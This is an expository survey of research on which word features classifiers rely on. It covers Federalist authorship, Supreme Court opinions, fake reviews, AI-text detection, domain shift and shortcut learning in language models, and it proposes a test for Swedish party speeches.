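Real authors do not use words at steady rates, and assuming that they do exaggerates the odds. Mosteller and Wallace therefore also used a formula that lets an author's rate vary from one text to another. For one text by Hamilton, this reduced the odds by a factor of about 22,000. With the more cautious formula, the odds still favoured Madison for all 12 disputed essays. Across six sets of starting assumptions, the lowest odds were about 240 to 1 for No. 55, 3,600 to 1 for No. 56 and 200,000 to 1 for the other ten. These figures do not include some final adjustments, and Time magazine reported odds of 80 to 1 for the least certain essay.

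A simpler analysis in the same paper shows why topic-free words suit the task. Mosteller and Wallace selected 20 words using about half the texts of known authorship and tested them on the rest. "Upon" separated the two authors' average scores by 3.3 standard deviations in the first half and 3.8 in the second. For a group of more meaningful words, such as "innovation" and "vigor", the separation fell from 2.7 to 0.9. Those words probably reflected what each man happened to be writing about.

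Language models trained on far more text do not necessarily do better. *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025) compared embeddings from large language models with a small statistical model built on function-word counts. The small model separated the two men's known essays more cleanly and again pointed to Madison. Embeddings capture what a text means, which may help little when both writers are arguing for the same constitution.

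The case for "upon" as a real signal is strong even by the causal standard Eisenstein proposed for labels that cause the text. Hamilton used the word more often than Madison across dozens of texts on various subjects, so if he had written one of Madison's essays, it would very probably have contained "upon" more often. The method assumes that each disputed essay has one main author, but some scholars believe both men contributed to them.

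### Telling Supreme Court justices apart

In *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions*, Rosenthal and Yoon (2011) applied the same idea to 1,112 majority opinions by eight justices from 1991 to 2009. They took the 70 common words from the Federalist study and dropped seven that were rare in the opinions, including "upon". For each pair of justices, they trained a linear classifier on the rates of the remaining 63 words in all but one of the pair's opinions, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every opinion.

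| Pair | Correct for the first justice | Correct for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Rehnquist and Breyer | 95% | 91% |
| Kennedy and Souter | 94% | 92% |
| Scalia and Kennedy | 87% | 92% |
| Rehnquist and Stevens | 69% | 80% |
| Rehnquist and Thomas | 61% | 66% |

The classifier was more than 80 percent accurate for every pair of justices except Rehnquist and Stevens and the pairs that included Thomas. Some of the differences in word use are large, and easy to see once someone points them out. Kennedy used "now" more than twice as often as Scalia, and "such" less than half as often.

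Rosenthal and Yoon asked a small number of constitutional scholars whether they could identify a justice by writing style alone, and the consensus was that they could not. Nobody tested the scholars, so this is evidence only of what they believe about their abilities.

It is also unclear whose style the classifier recognised, because law clerks often draft opinions. To measure how much a justice's style varied, Rosenthal and Yoon compared the count c of each word in each opinion with the count e expected if the justice had used it at the same rate throughout. For K opinions, their measure is

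   V = [ Σ (c − e)² / e ] / 63(K − 1)

V is about 1 if the opinions differ no more than chance would produce. It was 4.12 for Kennedy, who reportedly relied more on his clerks, and 3.13 for Scalia, who reportedly wrote most of his own opinions. These scores fit the reports but do not prove them. *War and Peace*, which has a single author, scored 2.68 when cut into pieces, while five other novels scored between 1.7 and 2.1.

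If clerks did much of the writing, the classifier may partly have recognised the clerks' styles. Leaving out one opinion at a time does not prevent this, since the training set can contain other opinions that the same clerk drafted. The function words would still carry real information about who wrote the text, but less about the person whose name is on it. The same ambiguity affects speeches in the Riksdag if members have speechwriters.

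### Reviews by people who never stayed at the hotel

The people who wrote the *Federalist Papers* had no reason to disguise their use of "upon". Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, studied writers who were trying to deceive their readers. The researchers paid 400 online workers a dollar each to write a fake positive review of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. Each worker received the hotel's name and website and had to imagine that a boss in its marketing department wanted the review. For comparison, the researchers used 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, similar in length to the fake ones.

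Three student volunteers each judged 160 reviews, half of them fake, and were right 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 percent of the time. Only the first did significantly better than guessing. All three were too trusting, and one called fewer than 12 percent of the reviews fake. They also hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.11 compared with 0.4 for the Riksdag annotators, so they do not seem to have shared even a mistaken idea of what a fake review looks like.

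A linear classifier that used single words reached 88.4 percent accuracy, and one that added word pairs and psychological word categories reached 89.8 percent. Even the frequencies of parts of speech, such as pronouns and prepositions, gave 73.0 percent. Ott and colleagues always tested on hotels absent from the training data, so the classifiers could not have succeeded by memorising facts about particular hotels. People also did poorly on a later set of negative reviews, for which *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) gives their accuracy as 61 percent, again below that of classifiers.

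"Chicago" was the strongest sign of a fake review. Others were "my", "I", "luxury", "experience", "vacation", "spa" and "husband". Signs of a truthful review included "on", "location", "floor", "bathroom", "small" and the dollar sign. Ott and colleagues link these to research finding that liars struggle to invent spatial details. Someone who has only seen a hotel's website can write about luxury or a husband more easily than about the size of the bathroom, which a guest may remember.

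The paper does not explain why "Chicago" is a cue, but the way the workers wrote their reviews suggests a reason. A guest posting on a Chicago hotel's page has no need to name the city, but a worker with little else to say may name it to sound specific. If this is right, the word reflects the worker's lack of knowledge about the hotel, and people could understand the cue once someone explained it.

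Such a feature is harder to understand in advance, because common beliefs about lying can lead people to expect the opposite pattern. Earlier research had found that liars say "I" less often, as if to distance themselves from the lie, but in these reviews "I" was a sign of deception. Ott and colleagues speculate that the workers stressed their own presence to make the reviews credible.

The differences between the real and fake reviews may also have causes other than lying. To avoid collecting fake reviews by mistake, the researchers excluded TripAdvisor users who had never posted before. The truthful writers were therefore all repeat reviewers, while the fake reviews came from workers on another website who may never have reviewed a hotel. Dollar signs and brackets could be habits of experienced reviewers, and "luxury" and "spa" could have come from the hotels' websites. The classifier's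 accuracy shows that the two sets of reviews differ in ways that people missed, but not how much of the difference comes from lying. To separate the effect of lying from differences between the writers, researchers could ask the same people to review one hotel they had visited and one they had not.

### A lawyer's keywords

People who make a judgement well may still fail to name words that are useful for making it. Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, studied a rule that lets US agencies withhold records of officials' discussions leading up to a decision. A lawyer with expertise in this area listed 12 keywords he expected to find in protected passages, including "recommendation", "proposal", "frank", "candid" and "option". He then read documents from the Clinton White House and labelled each paragraph as protected or not.

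A logistic regression trained on the lawyer's labels found 80 percent of the protected paragraphs in one official's files, and 63 percent of the paragraphs it flagged were protected. A search for any of his keywords found 32 percent, and 53 percent of the paragraphs it flagged were protected. In one training run, the classifier's 20 strongest signs of a protected paragraph included "counter", "doj" (the Department of Justice), "authority", "splitting" and "coordinator". Of the 20, only "option" was also on the lawyer's list.

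The mismatch shows that the lawyer could recognise a protected paragraph without knowing which words would distinguish it from the rest. It does not show that the classifier understood the rule better, because his judgement was the standard of correctness. Some of the classifier's words, such as "options", "idea" and "think", are close to what he had in mind. Others, such as "vouchers" and "accreditation", seem to come from the subjects of the files. When Baron and colleagues trained the classifier on one official's files and tested it on another's, it found 62 percent of the protected paragraphs, compared with 76 percent when both sets of paragraphs came from the second official. At least some of its words therefore reflected the files it was trained on rather than the legal rule.

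### Recognising text written by a machine

Daphne Ippolito and colleagues studied how people and classifiers recognise machine-written text in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2020). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A program that picks from all of them sometimes chooses an odd word that a reader notices. Restricting the choice to the most likely words, say the top 40, makes the text more convincing to people but gives it an unusual distribution of words that a classifier can detect.

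In an invented example, people choose a word outside the model's top 40 at 15 percent of positions. A 200-word human passage would then contain about 30 such words, and a passage from the program restricted to those 40 would contain none. Each sentence could look normal to a reader even though the passage is extremely unlikely to be human. Ippolito and colleagues concluded that people and classifiers relied on different cues, and that passages of several sentences still fooled trained raters more than 30 percent of the time.

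Those experiments used GPT-2, a model from 2019, but function words also distinguish later machine-written text from human writing. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 essays and encyclopedia entries by people with ChatGPT-3.5 texts on the same topics, using principal component analysis on the rates of 27 function words. The reported test statistic implies that, along the main direction of difference, a randomly chosen human text scored higher than a randomly chosen ChatGPT text about 92 percent of the time.

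ChatGPT used fewer function words overall but more "and", often to join nouns or adjectives. The human texts, especially the essays, contained more "not", "that" and "this". Dentella and colleagues found that ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries resembled each other more than the human ones did, although changing the instructions reduced the similarity. ChatGPT-3.5 is an old model, so these words may not identify text from current models.

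People can become very good at detecting AI-generated text. For a 2025 paper, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer had annotators read 300 articles, some written by people and some by newer models such as GPT-4o. Annotators who rarely used such models did little better than guessing. The majority vote of five annotators who often used them for writing was wrong about only one article, and this group beat most of the automatic detectors in the study. The five had received no training or feedback for the task.

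In their explanations, the experts mentioned words they had come to associate with language models, as well as formality, originality and clarity. This is good evidence that people miss some signals because they lack experience. But an overused word or a formulaic ending is easier to notice than a slightly higher rate of "and", so the result does not show that the experts had learned the cues in function words.

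### Predictive patterns in images

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave the most general argument for this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For example, tiny changes to the pixels can make a classifier label a picture of a dog as a cat, even though people still see a dog. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes alter patterns that really help distinguish dogs from cats, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as a malfunction.

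With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y × f(x) over the data is positive. The feature is robust if the average stays positive after an opponent has made the worst permitted small change δ to each image:

   average of [ smallest value of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a faint pattern has an average value of 0.1 in pictures of dogs and −0.1 in pictures of cats, and an invisible change to a picture can shift the value by 0.3 in either direction. The pattern is useful because the average of y × f(x) is 0.1, where f(x) is the pattern's value and y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. It is not robust because an opponent can reduce that average to −0.2.

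To test whether classifiers use such patterns, the researchers changed every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, until a trained classifier assigned it to another class. They then labelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", and nearly all the labels would seem wrong to a person. A new classifier trained only on these images was 63 percent accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

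In a stricter version, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so every picture of a dog might be labelled "frog". Anyone who learned from the visible shapes would then call every ordinary dog a frog, but the new classifier was 44 percent accurate on ordinary pictures. It must have learned about frogs from faint patterns in pictures that looked like dogs.

The experiment shows that some features invisible to people are predictive, but not that all adversarial examples rely on them. Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 with a method for making examples that fool a classifier without containing such features. The ordinary test pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures, so a faint pattern that comes from how people collected CIFAR-10 would pass this test as easily as one that comes from the fur of real cats. The result is therefore compatible with the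 view that many of these features are artefacts.

Judy Gichoya and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), because they also tested on data from other sources. They trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which doctors are not known to be able to do. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, while the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including those from sources not used in training.

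The researchers looked for an explanation and did not find one. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diseases predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still predict race when the researchers filtered the images so heavily that people could no longer tell they were X-rays. Something in the images is linked to race at several hospitals, but nobody knows what it is.

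### Real signals and bad decisions

A real signal can still be a bad reason for a decision. Suppose 200 patients have a disease, 100 in each of two racial groups, and doctors have diagnosed 90 in one group and 70 in the other. A network trained to predict these diagnoses from X-rays can match them more closely by using race. It would then be more likely to miss the disease in the group where doctors missed more cases. The link between race and the recorded diagnosis is real, but the network is meant to find the disease. A doctor who checks the X-ray would not notice that the network had used race, because people cannot see race in an X-ray.

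The problem with using such cues on hotel reviews is that they can flag many honest writers. Half of the reviews in the researchers' data were fake. If only 5 percent of the reviews on a website are fake and a classifier is right about 90 percent of both kinds, then among 10,000 reviews it will flag 450 fake ones and 950 honest ones. About two thirds of the flagged reviews will be honest, and a writer flagged for mentioning Chicago has no way to rebut it. Paid writers who learn about the cue can also stop naming the city, whereas Hamilton and Madison could no longer change how they used "upon".

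A defender of the real-signal view can accept all this, because the view concerns what a feature reveals. A weak or unexplained signal can still help decide where a person should look. Baron and colleagues intended their classifier to suggest passages for review and leave the decision to a lawyer. The lawyer can then check a highlighted paragraph against the law, which does not address the word "coordinator".

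## Whether the signals survive a change of data

Testing on a random sample of speeches cannot show whether "also" is one talkative Moderate's habit or the whole party's, because the sample contains speeches by the same members as the training set. More generally, testing on held-out data from the same source cannot distinguish an artefact from a lasting signal. That requires shifted data, which come from other speakers, another period or another medium.

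### Stop words in film reviews and tweets

Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, measured how much stop words alone reveal about the correct label in six tasks. Three involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and a fourth did the same with Yelp reviews of businesses. The fifth involved classifying tweets by positive or negative emotion, and the sixth, BoolQ, consisted of yes/no questions about a passage. Each task had equal numbers of both labels, so random guessing would be right half the time.

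The researchers deleted everything except the stop words, shuffled what was left and trained BERT on the result. It was right for 58 percent of the tweets, 60 to 69 percent of the film reviews and 77 percent of the Yelp reviews. With full texts, BERT scored between 85 and 98 percent on these five tasks. On BoolQ it scored 66.9 percent with the full text and 63.1 percent with shuffled stop words. A much simpler method did about as well as BERT on three of the six tasks. It scores each text by adding up, over its stop words x,

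   ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where P(x) and Q(x) are the word's shares of all stop words in positive and negative training texts. A total above zero means "positive".

Some of this signal is easy to understand. The researchers took their stop words from NLTK, a programming library whose list includes "no", "not" and "very", and most people would expect more negations in a bad review.

Liusie and colleagues trained two models on full film reviews from IMDb and tested them on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and on tweets. One was BERT, and the other had the same design but started from random settings instead of those BERT had learned from general text. The table gives their accuracy on full texts and on shuffled stop words.

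| Model and test input | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 94.2% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| BERT, stop words only | 57.7% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| Random start, full text | 88.2% | 73.7% | 59.1% |
| Random start, stop words only | 60.0% | 57.3% | 50.5% |

The stop words kept some of their predictive value on film reviews from another website, Rotten Tomatoes, where accuracy was 57.3 percent. With 1,840 test reviews, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so this result is about six standard errors above guessing. The same words had no predictive value on tweets.

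A useless cue does harm only if the model still follows it, so the researchers tested for this by ranking the tweets by how closely their stop words resembled those of positive IMDb reviews. The model trained from random weights classified high-ranking tweets as positive more often than their true labels justified. BERT showed only a mild version of this bias, which suggests that training on general text had made it less dependent on these cues.

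Liusie and colleagues conclude that stop words are unnecessary for good accuracy on the original domain and can reduce accuracy on others. The ranking supports the second claim for the model with the random start. But tweets also differ from IMDb reviews in subject, length and content words, so the ranking doesn't show how much of that model's 29-point fall between IMDb and Twitter came from stop words. Training the models with the stop words removed and comparing their accuracy on all three sources would help answer this, but the main text includes no such test.

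### Function words when authors change subject or medium

Researchers who identify authors choose function words because they expect these words to remain useful when the topic changes. Menon and Choi tested this in *Domain Independent Authorship Attribution without Domain Adaptation* (2011), using mostly nineteenth-century prose from Project Gutenberg, an online book archive. In the strictest test, they trained a classifier on five authors' books in the library category "Language and Literature" and had it identify who wrote 37 books on other subjects.

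A list of 659 stop words identified the author of 36 of the 37 books. The next best method, which gave high scores to phrases that one author used across several subjects and other authors rarely used, identified 35. Words for moods identified 30, sequences of three parts of speech 24, and common three-word phrases 21. The part-of-speech sequences had reached 92 percent in an easier test with 14 authors, whose subjects appeared in both the training and test books.

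The result also depended on having whole books. When Menon and Choi used only the first tenth of each one, the stop words identified 24 of the 37.

Overdorf, Dutko and Greenstadt, in *Blogs and Twitter Feeds*, repeated the method on groups of ten bloggers who also had Twitter accounts. They trained on 3,500 words of each person's blog and tested on 500-word pieces. Stop words identified the author of 60.5 percent of the blog pieces but only 32.9 percent of the Twitter pieces, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When they trained on all the available blog posts, an average of 21,153 words per author, accuracy on Twitter was 31.2 percent, so a lack of training text does not explain the drop.

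Other features did poorly too. *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* (Overdorf and Greenstadt, 2016), a larger study that added Reddit comments, used a broad set of features that included function words, other words, letters and punctuation. Accuracy fell from 83.5 percent within one medium to 34.3 percent across media. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes function words in that study as among the best features but still "far from sufficient".

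These results are compatible with those from Project Gutenberg because the data changed in different ways. The novelists and essayists moved to new subjects but kept writing long, published prose. The bloggers moved to a medium that then limited messages to 140 characters, and people drop words and abbreviate when they are short of space. A feature fails when the change in the data also affects that feature, and a character limit affects function words more than a new subject does.

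A change of medium can also break a classifier without removing the difference it relies on. Suppose one blogger uses "the" 60 times per thousand words and another uses it 50 times, and a classifier separates them with a cut-off of 55. On Twitter, both use it 20 fewer times per thousand words, so their rates fall to 40 and 30. The classifier now attributes everything to the second blogger, although the difference between them is as large as before and a cut-off of 35 would separate them.

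This may be why Overdorf and Greenstadt did better when they added tweets by other people to the training data, since those tweets show how writing on Twitter differs in general. Together with methods that combine several predictions, this raised accuracy across media to up to 70 percent. The features that changed most between blogs and tweets were also among the most informative, and removing them lowered accuracy from 37.6 to about 31 percent.

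Wang argues that no feature is inherently independent of topic, because whether it varies with topic also depends on how researchers encode it and which texts they compare. He reviews a study of two Greek journalists in which four of ten common function words varied significantly with the topic. When the researchers kept only 22 features that did not vary with the topic, a classifier could no longer tell articles on politics from articles on culture, but its accuracy at telling the journalists apart fell only from 96 to 93 percent.

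Wang's survey also gives examples of other kinds of change:

- Twenty-one students wrote in six genres on six topics. A classifier identified them with 94 percent accuracy on a new topic and 82 percent in a new genre.
- Nine authors wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese. Classifiers that used function words and characters did well within either form, but those trained on classical texts were close to guessing on vernacular ones.
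- For six French novelists, a classifier's average probability that two works had the same author fell from 0.95 when they appeared within a year of each other to 0.81 when they were fifteen years apart.

All these studies tested the classifier on people whose writing was in its training data. A party classifier also has to work on politicians who were not in that data. Authorship studies show that function words identify individuals well, so a party classifier can use them to recognise a member of parliament and assign that member's party, a method that would fail on new politicians.

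### Editing a review to reverse its label

Researchers can change the texts they have instead of collecting data from a new source. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to rewrite IMDb film reviews so that positive ones became negative and negative ones became positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make only the necessary changes. Some replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing", while others added sarcasm or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8.

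Workers had no reason to change words such as "it", "my", "has" and "will", although these words helped predict the sentiment of the original reviews. Suppose "it" appears in 600 positive and 400 negative originals. If the workers keep the word and reverse every label, the word appears in 400 positive and 600 negative edited reviews. In the combined set, it appears in 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, so it no longer helps predict sentiment. Du and colleagues had tried to weaken such cues by changing how the model learns, whereas this method changes the data.

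The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier and of BERT on original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

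The linear classifier's fall from 80 to 51 percent does not prove that it relied on artefacts, because the test is unusually harsh. A weak cue might persist, fade or reverse in a new source, whereas every cue that the workers left alone in the edited reviews reverses.

Tests on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews are more informative, because nobody arranged for the cues to reverse there. Kaushik and colleagues compared models trained on the combined set with models trained on the same number of original reviews. On Amazon, Twitter and Yelp respectively, the combined set raised the linear classifier's accuracy by 2.4, 5.3 and 5.8 points, and BERT's by 5.1, 3.6 and 4.1 points. Across five kinds of model and these three sources, it raised accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the original IMDb reviews, it lowered the accuracy of the linear classifier and BERT by between one and two points.

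This is good but not conclusive evidence that features people consider irrelevant to sentiment are less reliable in new sources. The edited pairs may also have taught the models more about words of praise and blame, and most of the gain could come from that rather than from ignoring "it" and "my".

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) examines what happens when workers edit only some of the features that matter. For example, a worker might change "I recommend this brilliant film" to "I recommend this dreadful film to no one". If many workers do this, "recommend" becomes equally common in positive and negative reviews, and a classifier trained on them learns to rely on it less, even though it is a real sign of approval.

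Kaushik and colleagues' own data suggest that this risk is real. They gave each review to two workers, and on average both workers changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed. In the longest reviews, the overlap was 16 percent. Howard, Singer and colleagues also criticised minimal edits as too simple in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022). They had a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings training on these rewrites worked better than training on edits by people.

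The method would be a poor way to settle the dispute about the Riksdag speeches. A person who rewrites a Social Democratic speech to sound like a Moderate would probably change "tax cuts" and leave "also" alone. Training on both versions would then make "also" useless for telling the parties apart, even if Moderates have used the word more often for decades. Editing a speech cannot change the speaker's party, as Eisenstein's distinction implies. The edits would reflect the editor's beliefs about the parties, and the dispute is over whether those beliefs leave something out.

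### A proposed test for the Swedish parties

The following design is a proposal, not a reported experiment. It would train three logistic regressions on the Riksdag speeches, one on function words, one on content words and one on both. Names of parties and politicians and set phrases of debate, such as "talman", would be left out of all three. Each classifier would then face increasingly different test speeches:

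1. Split the speeches at random, as Saynova and colleagues appear to have done, to get a baseline.
2. Split the members instead, so that nobody has speeches in both training and test data.
3. Keep the members separate and also hold out whole periods. Train on the sessions from 1994/95 to 2005/06, then test on 2006/07 to 2013/14 and on 2014/15 to 2017/18.

Both test periods in the third step are later than the training period, but only the first has a different governing party. The Social Democrats governed during the training period, the Moderates led the government from 2006 to 2014, and the Social Democrats then returned to power. A change of government can affect the use of "but" and "not" as well as "tax cuts", because opposition members attack policies and ministers defend them.

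All training sets should be the same size, with equal numbers of speeches per party and a limit on speeches per member. The uncertainty should also reflect the number of members. Suppose the test set has 12,000 speeches, 100 from each of 120 members, and the classifier's successes on one member's speeches have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the measured accuracy then grows by a factor of

   1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9

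so 12,000 speeches are worth about 1,100 independent ones. At 75 percent accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 points instead of 0.4.

| Result for function words | What it would support |
|---|---|
| About 50% on new members | The artefact view: the classifier had recognised individuals |
| Well above 50% on new members, but about 50% in both later periods | A real party difference that did not last |
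| Below 50% only when the Moderates govern | A difference between government and opposition |
| Well above 50% on new members in every period | The real-signal view |
| Adding them to content words lowers accuracy on new data | The artefact view, with evidence of harm |

Content words need the same tests, because political issues change too. If their accuracy fell more than that of function words from one period to another, the pattern would be similar to the one in Menon and Choi's books, and the words political scientists trust would be the less stable guide. BERT was more accurate on speeches with political explanations, but those speeches came from the same source as its training data, so the result doesn't show whether content words remain reliable when the data changes.

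To measure how much accuracy speaker recognition can produce, one could also assign each member at random to one of two invented parties and train the function-word classifier to predict the assigned party. Any accuracy clearly above 50 percent on a random split of speeches would have to come from recognising members or something tied to them, such as their constituencies or the debates they attend. On speeches by new members, accuracy should be about 50 percent.

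Anyone who sees accuracy fall should also check the area under the curve before concluding that the signal is lost. This measure does not depend on a cut-off, so it would show whether the parties still differed in their use of "also" even if both had started to say it less often.

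## Whether language models with broad knowledge still rely on surface cues

Saynova and colleagues proposed that classifiers trained on labelled examples for a single task use features people ignore because they lack people's background knowledge. Before developers adapt a large language model to follow instructions, it learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which contains much of what people have written about taxes, parties and parliaments. If missing knowledge explains why classifiers use words such as "also", large language models should depend on such words much less.

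### Classification without examples

In zero-shot classification, a large language model classifies a text given only the names of the classes, with no labelled examples of the task. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, asked eight models whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. GPT-4 was right 93.0 percent of the time, and Mistral-7B, the least accurate, was right 80.5 percent of the time.

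The model has to rely on the meaning of the labels here. Unlike a logistic regression, it could not identify what to look for if the labels were random strings. However, the sentences have been public since 2013, so the models' training data may have included some of them with their labels.

### Do models group things as people do?

Murphy and Medin argued that people's theories of the world determine which things count as similar. A model whose similarity judgements match people's might therefore have acquired some of the same knowledge.

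In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared clusters based on language models' embeddings with human categories. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They clustered the items using embeddings from more than 40 models and measured the overlap with the human categories on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groups. The models scored about 0.55 at their best layers.

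The agreement was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the embedding of "robin" should be closer to that of "bird". For most models, the rank correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2. BERT, which is far smaller than most of the others, reached 0.38.

Human-like categories are weak evidence of human-like knowledge, because Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that build embeddings only from which words occur near each other, matched human categories about as well as the large models did. The poor results on typicality are not conclusive either, because a model asked which bird is more typical might not give the answer its embedding distances suggest. The method also requires access to a model's embeddings, so Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

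They found another difference by scoring each grouping on

   L = I(X; C) + β × D

where I(X; C) is how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is, D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and β sets the balance between them. The models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories, which Shani and colleagues interpret as a preference for compact statistics over distinctions that help people reason. But the clustering method they used searches for groups with a small D, which favours the models' clusters over categories that people formed for other purposes.

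Image models also match people better on some distinctions than on others. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) asked people to pick the odd one out of three images. When the choice depended on the boundary of a category, image classifiers and models trained on images with text agreed with the majority 82 to 94 percent of the time, compared with a human benchmark of 89 percent. When the images came from broadly different categories, the models they tested agreed only 36 to 57 percent of the time, compared with a human benchmark of 62 percent and 33 percent for guessing.

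One classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Adding knowledge from text did not solve the problem. Google trained Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both text and images, but they only matched or slightly outperformed the better image models.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then fitted a model to existing human judgements, used it to simulate many more, and trained the image models on the result. Agreement on the broad distinctions rose to 66–69 percent, which can exceed the human benchmark because the models only have to match the majority answer. The retrained models were also more accurate on shifted data, so weighting features more as people do had practical benefits.

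### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

A model can have the knowledge a question requires and still respond to the form of the sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. They built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own template. They trained three sizes of OLMo-2 on these examples, after the models had already learned from about 3 trillion tokens of text.

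The researchers tested each model with five versions of the prompts, which the paper illustrates with a question about Paris. The table shows how the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored when the template matched the kind of fact being tested and when it came from another area.

| Version | Illustration | Usual template | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
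| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent (random words, same parts of speech) | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase (same meaning, new structure) | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 is less surprising given how the statements were written. To keep the wording from revealing the subject, Shaib and colleagues linked the two things in each statement with a neutral phrase, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". In training, each wording always appeared with the same kind of fact, so it was one of the few clues to which fact to supply. A person who had learned from these sentences might also hesitate if "Paris" appeared in the wording that had always introduced a genre.

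The equal scores for synonyms and antonyms are better evidence that form can override meaning, since a person would notice that the antonym had changed or spoiled the statement. But the sequence of parts of speech cannot have been enough on its own, because the model was right on only 13 percent of the disfluent prompts, which kept that sequence.

Shaib and colleagues also tested released models without retraining them. In one test, they replaced words in the instructions for classifying the sentiment of tweets with synonyms. OLMo-2 7B then scored 0.85 with templates they classed as familiar and 0.48 with the others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data, and the researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative.

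A further problem is that the researchers counted a template as familiar for a given text if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. Some texts and instructions are clearer than others, and a model that gets those right will tend to get them right again after a few words are replaced with synonyms. Part of the gap would therefore appear even if the model had learned no link between template and subject. The constructed data avoid this problem because the researchers decided in advance which template belonged to which fact.

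### Too much weight on "not", and too little

Negation was one of the best-known artefacts in language inference data, and it affected early large language models too. Yuan and colleagues built tests for six shortcuts, including word overlap between the two sentences, the position of irrelevant text and a biblical style. For the negation test, they added a true but irrelevant phrase, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis in sentence pairs from MultiNLI. This did not change the correct label, but GPT-4's accuracy without examples in the prompt fell from 85.6 to 54.3 percent, and it predicted "contradiction" more often.

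Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on this test only slightly, to 58.3 percent. It helped more on pairs such as "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and "The student waited", where the first sentence does not imply the second. GPT-4's accuracy on these pairs rose from 80 to 94 percent. Giving the models three labelled examples often made them worse. LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy fell from 40.7 to 3.6 percent on pairs that shared all their words but where the second sentence did not follow from the first. These models date from 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

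A 2026 study found that models can also give "not" too little weight. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six models pairs of sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair they compared the scores of two possible answers, say "frog" and "dog":

   Δ = score of "dog" − score of "frog"

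The models ranked the right answer higher in 92 to 97 percent of the sentences without a negation, but in only 45 to 58 percent of those with one. Yet inserting "not" moved Δ in the right direction in 95 to 98 percent of the pairs. If Δ is −5 without "not" and −1 with it, for example, the word has had an effect, but "frog" still ranks higher.

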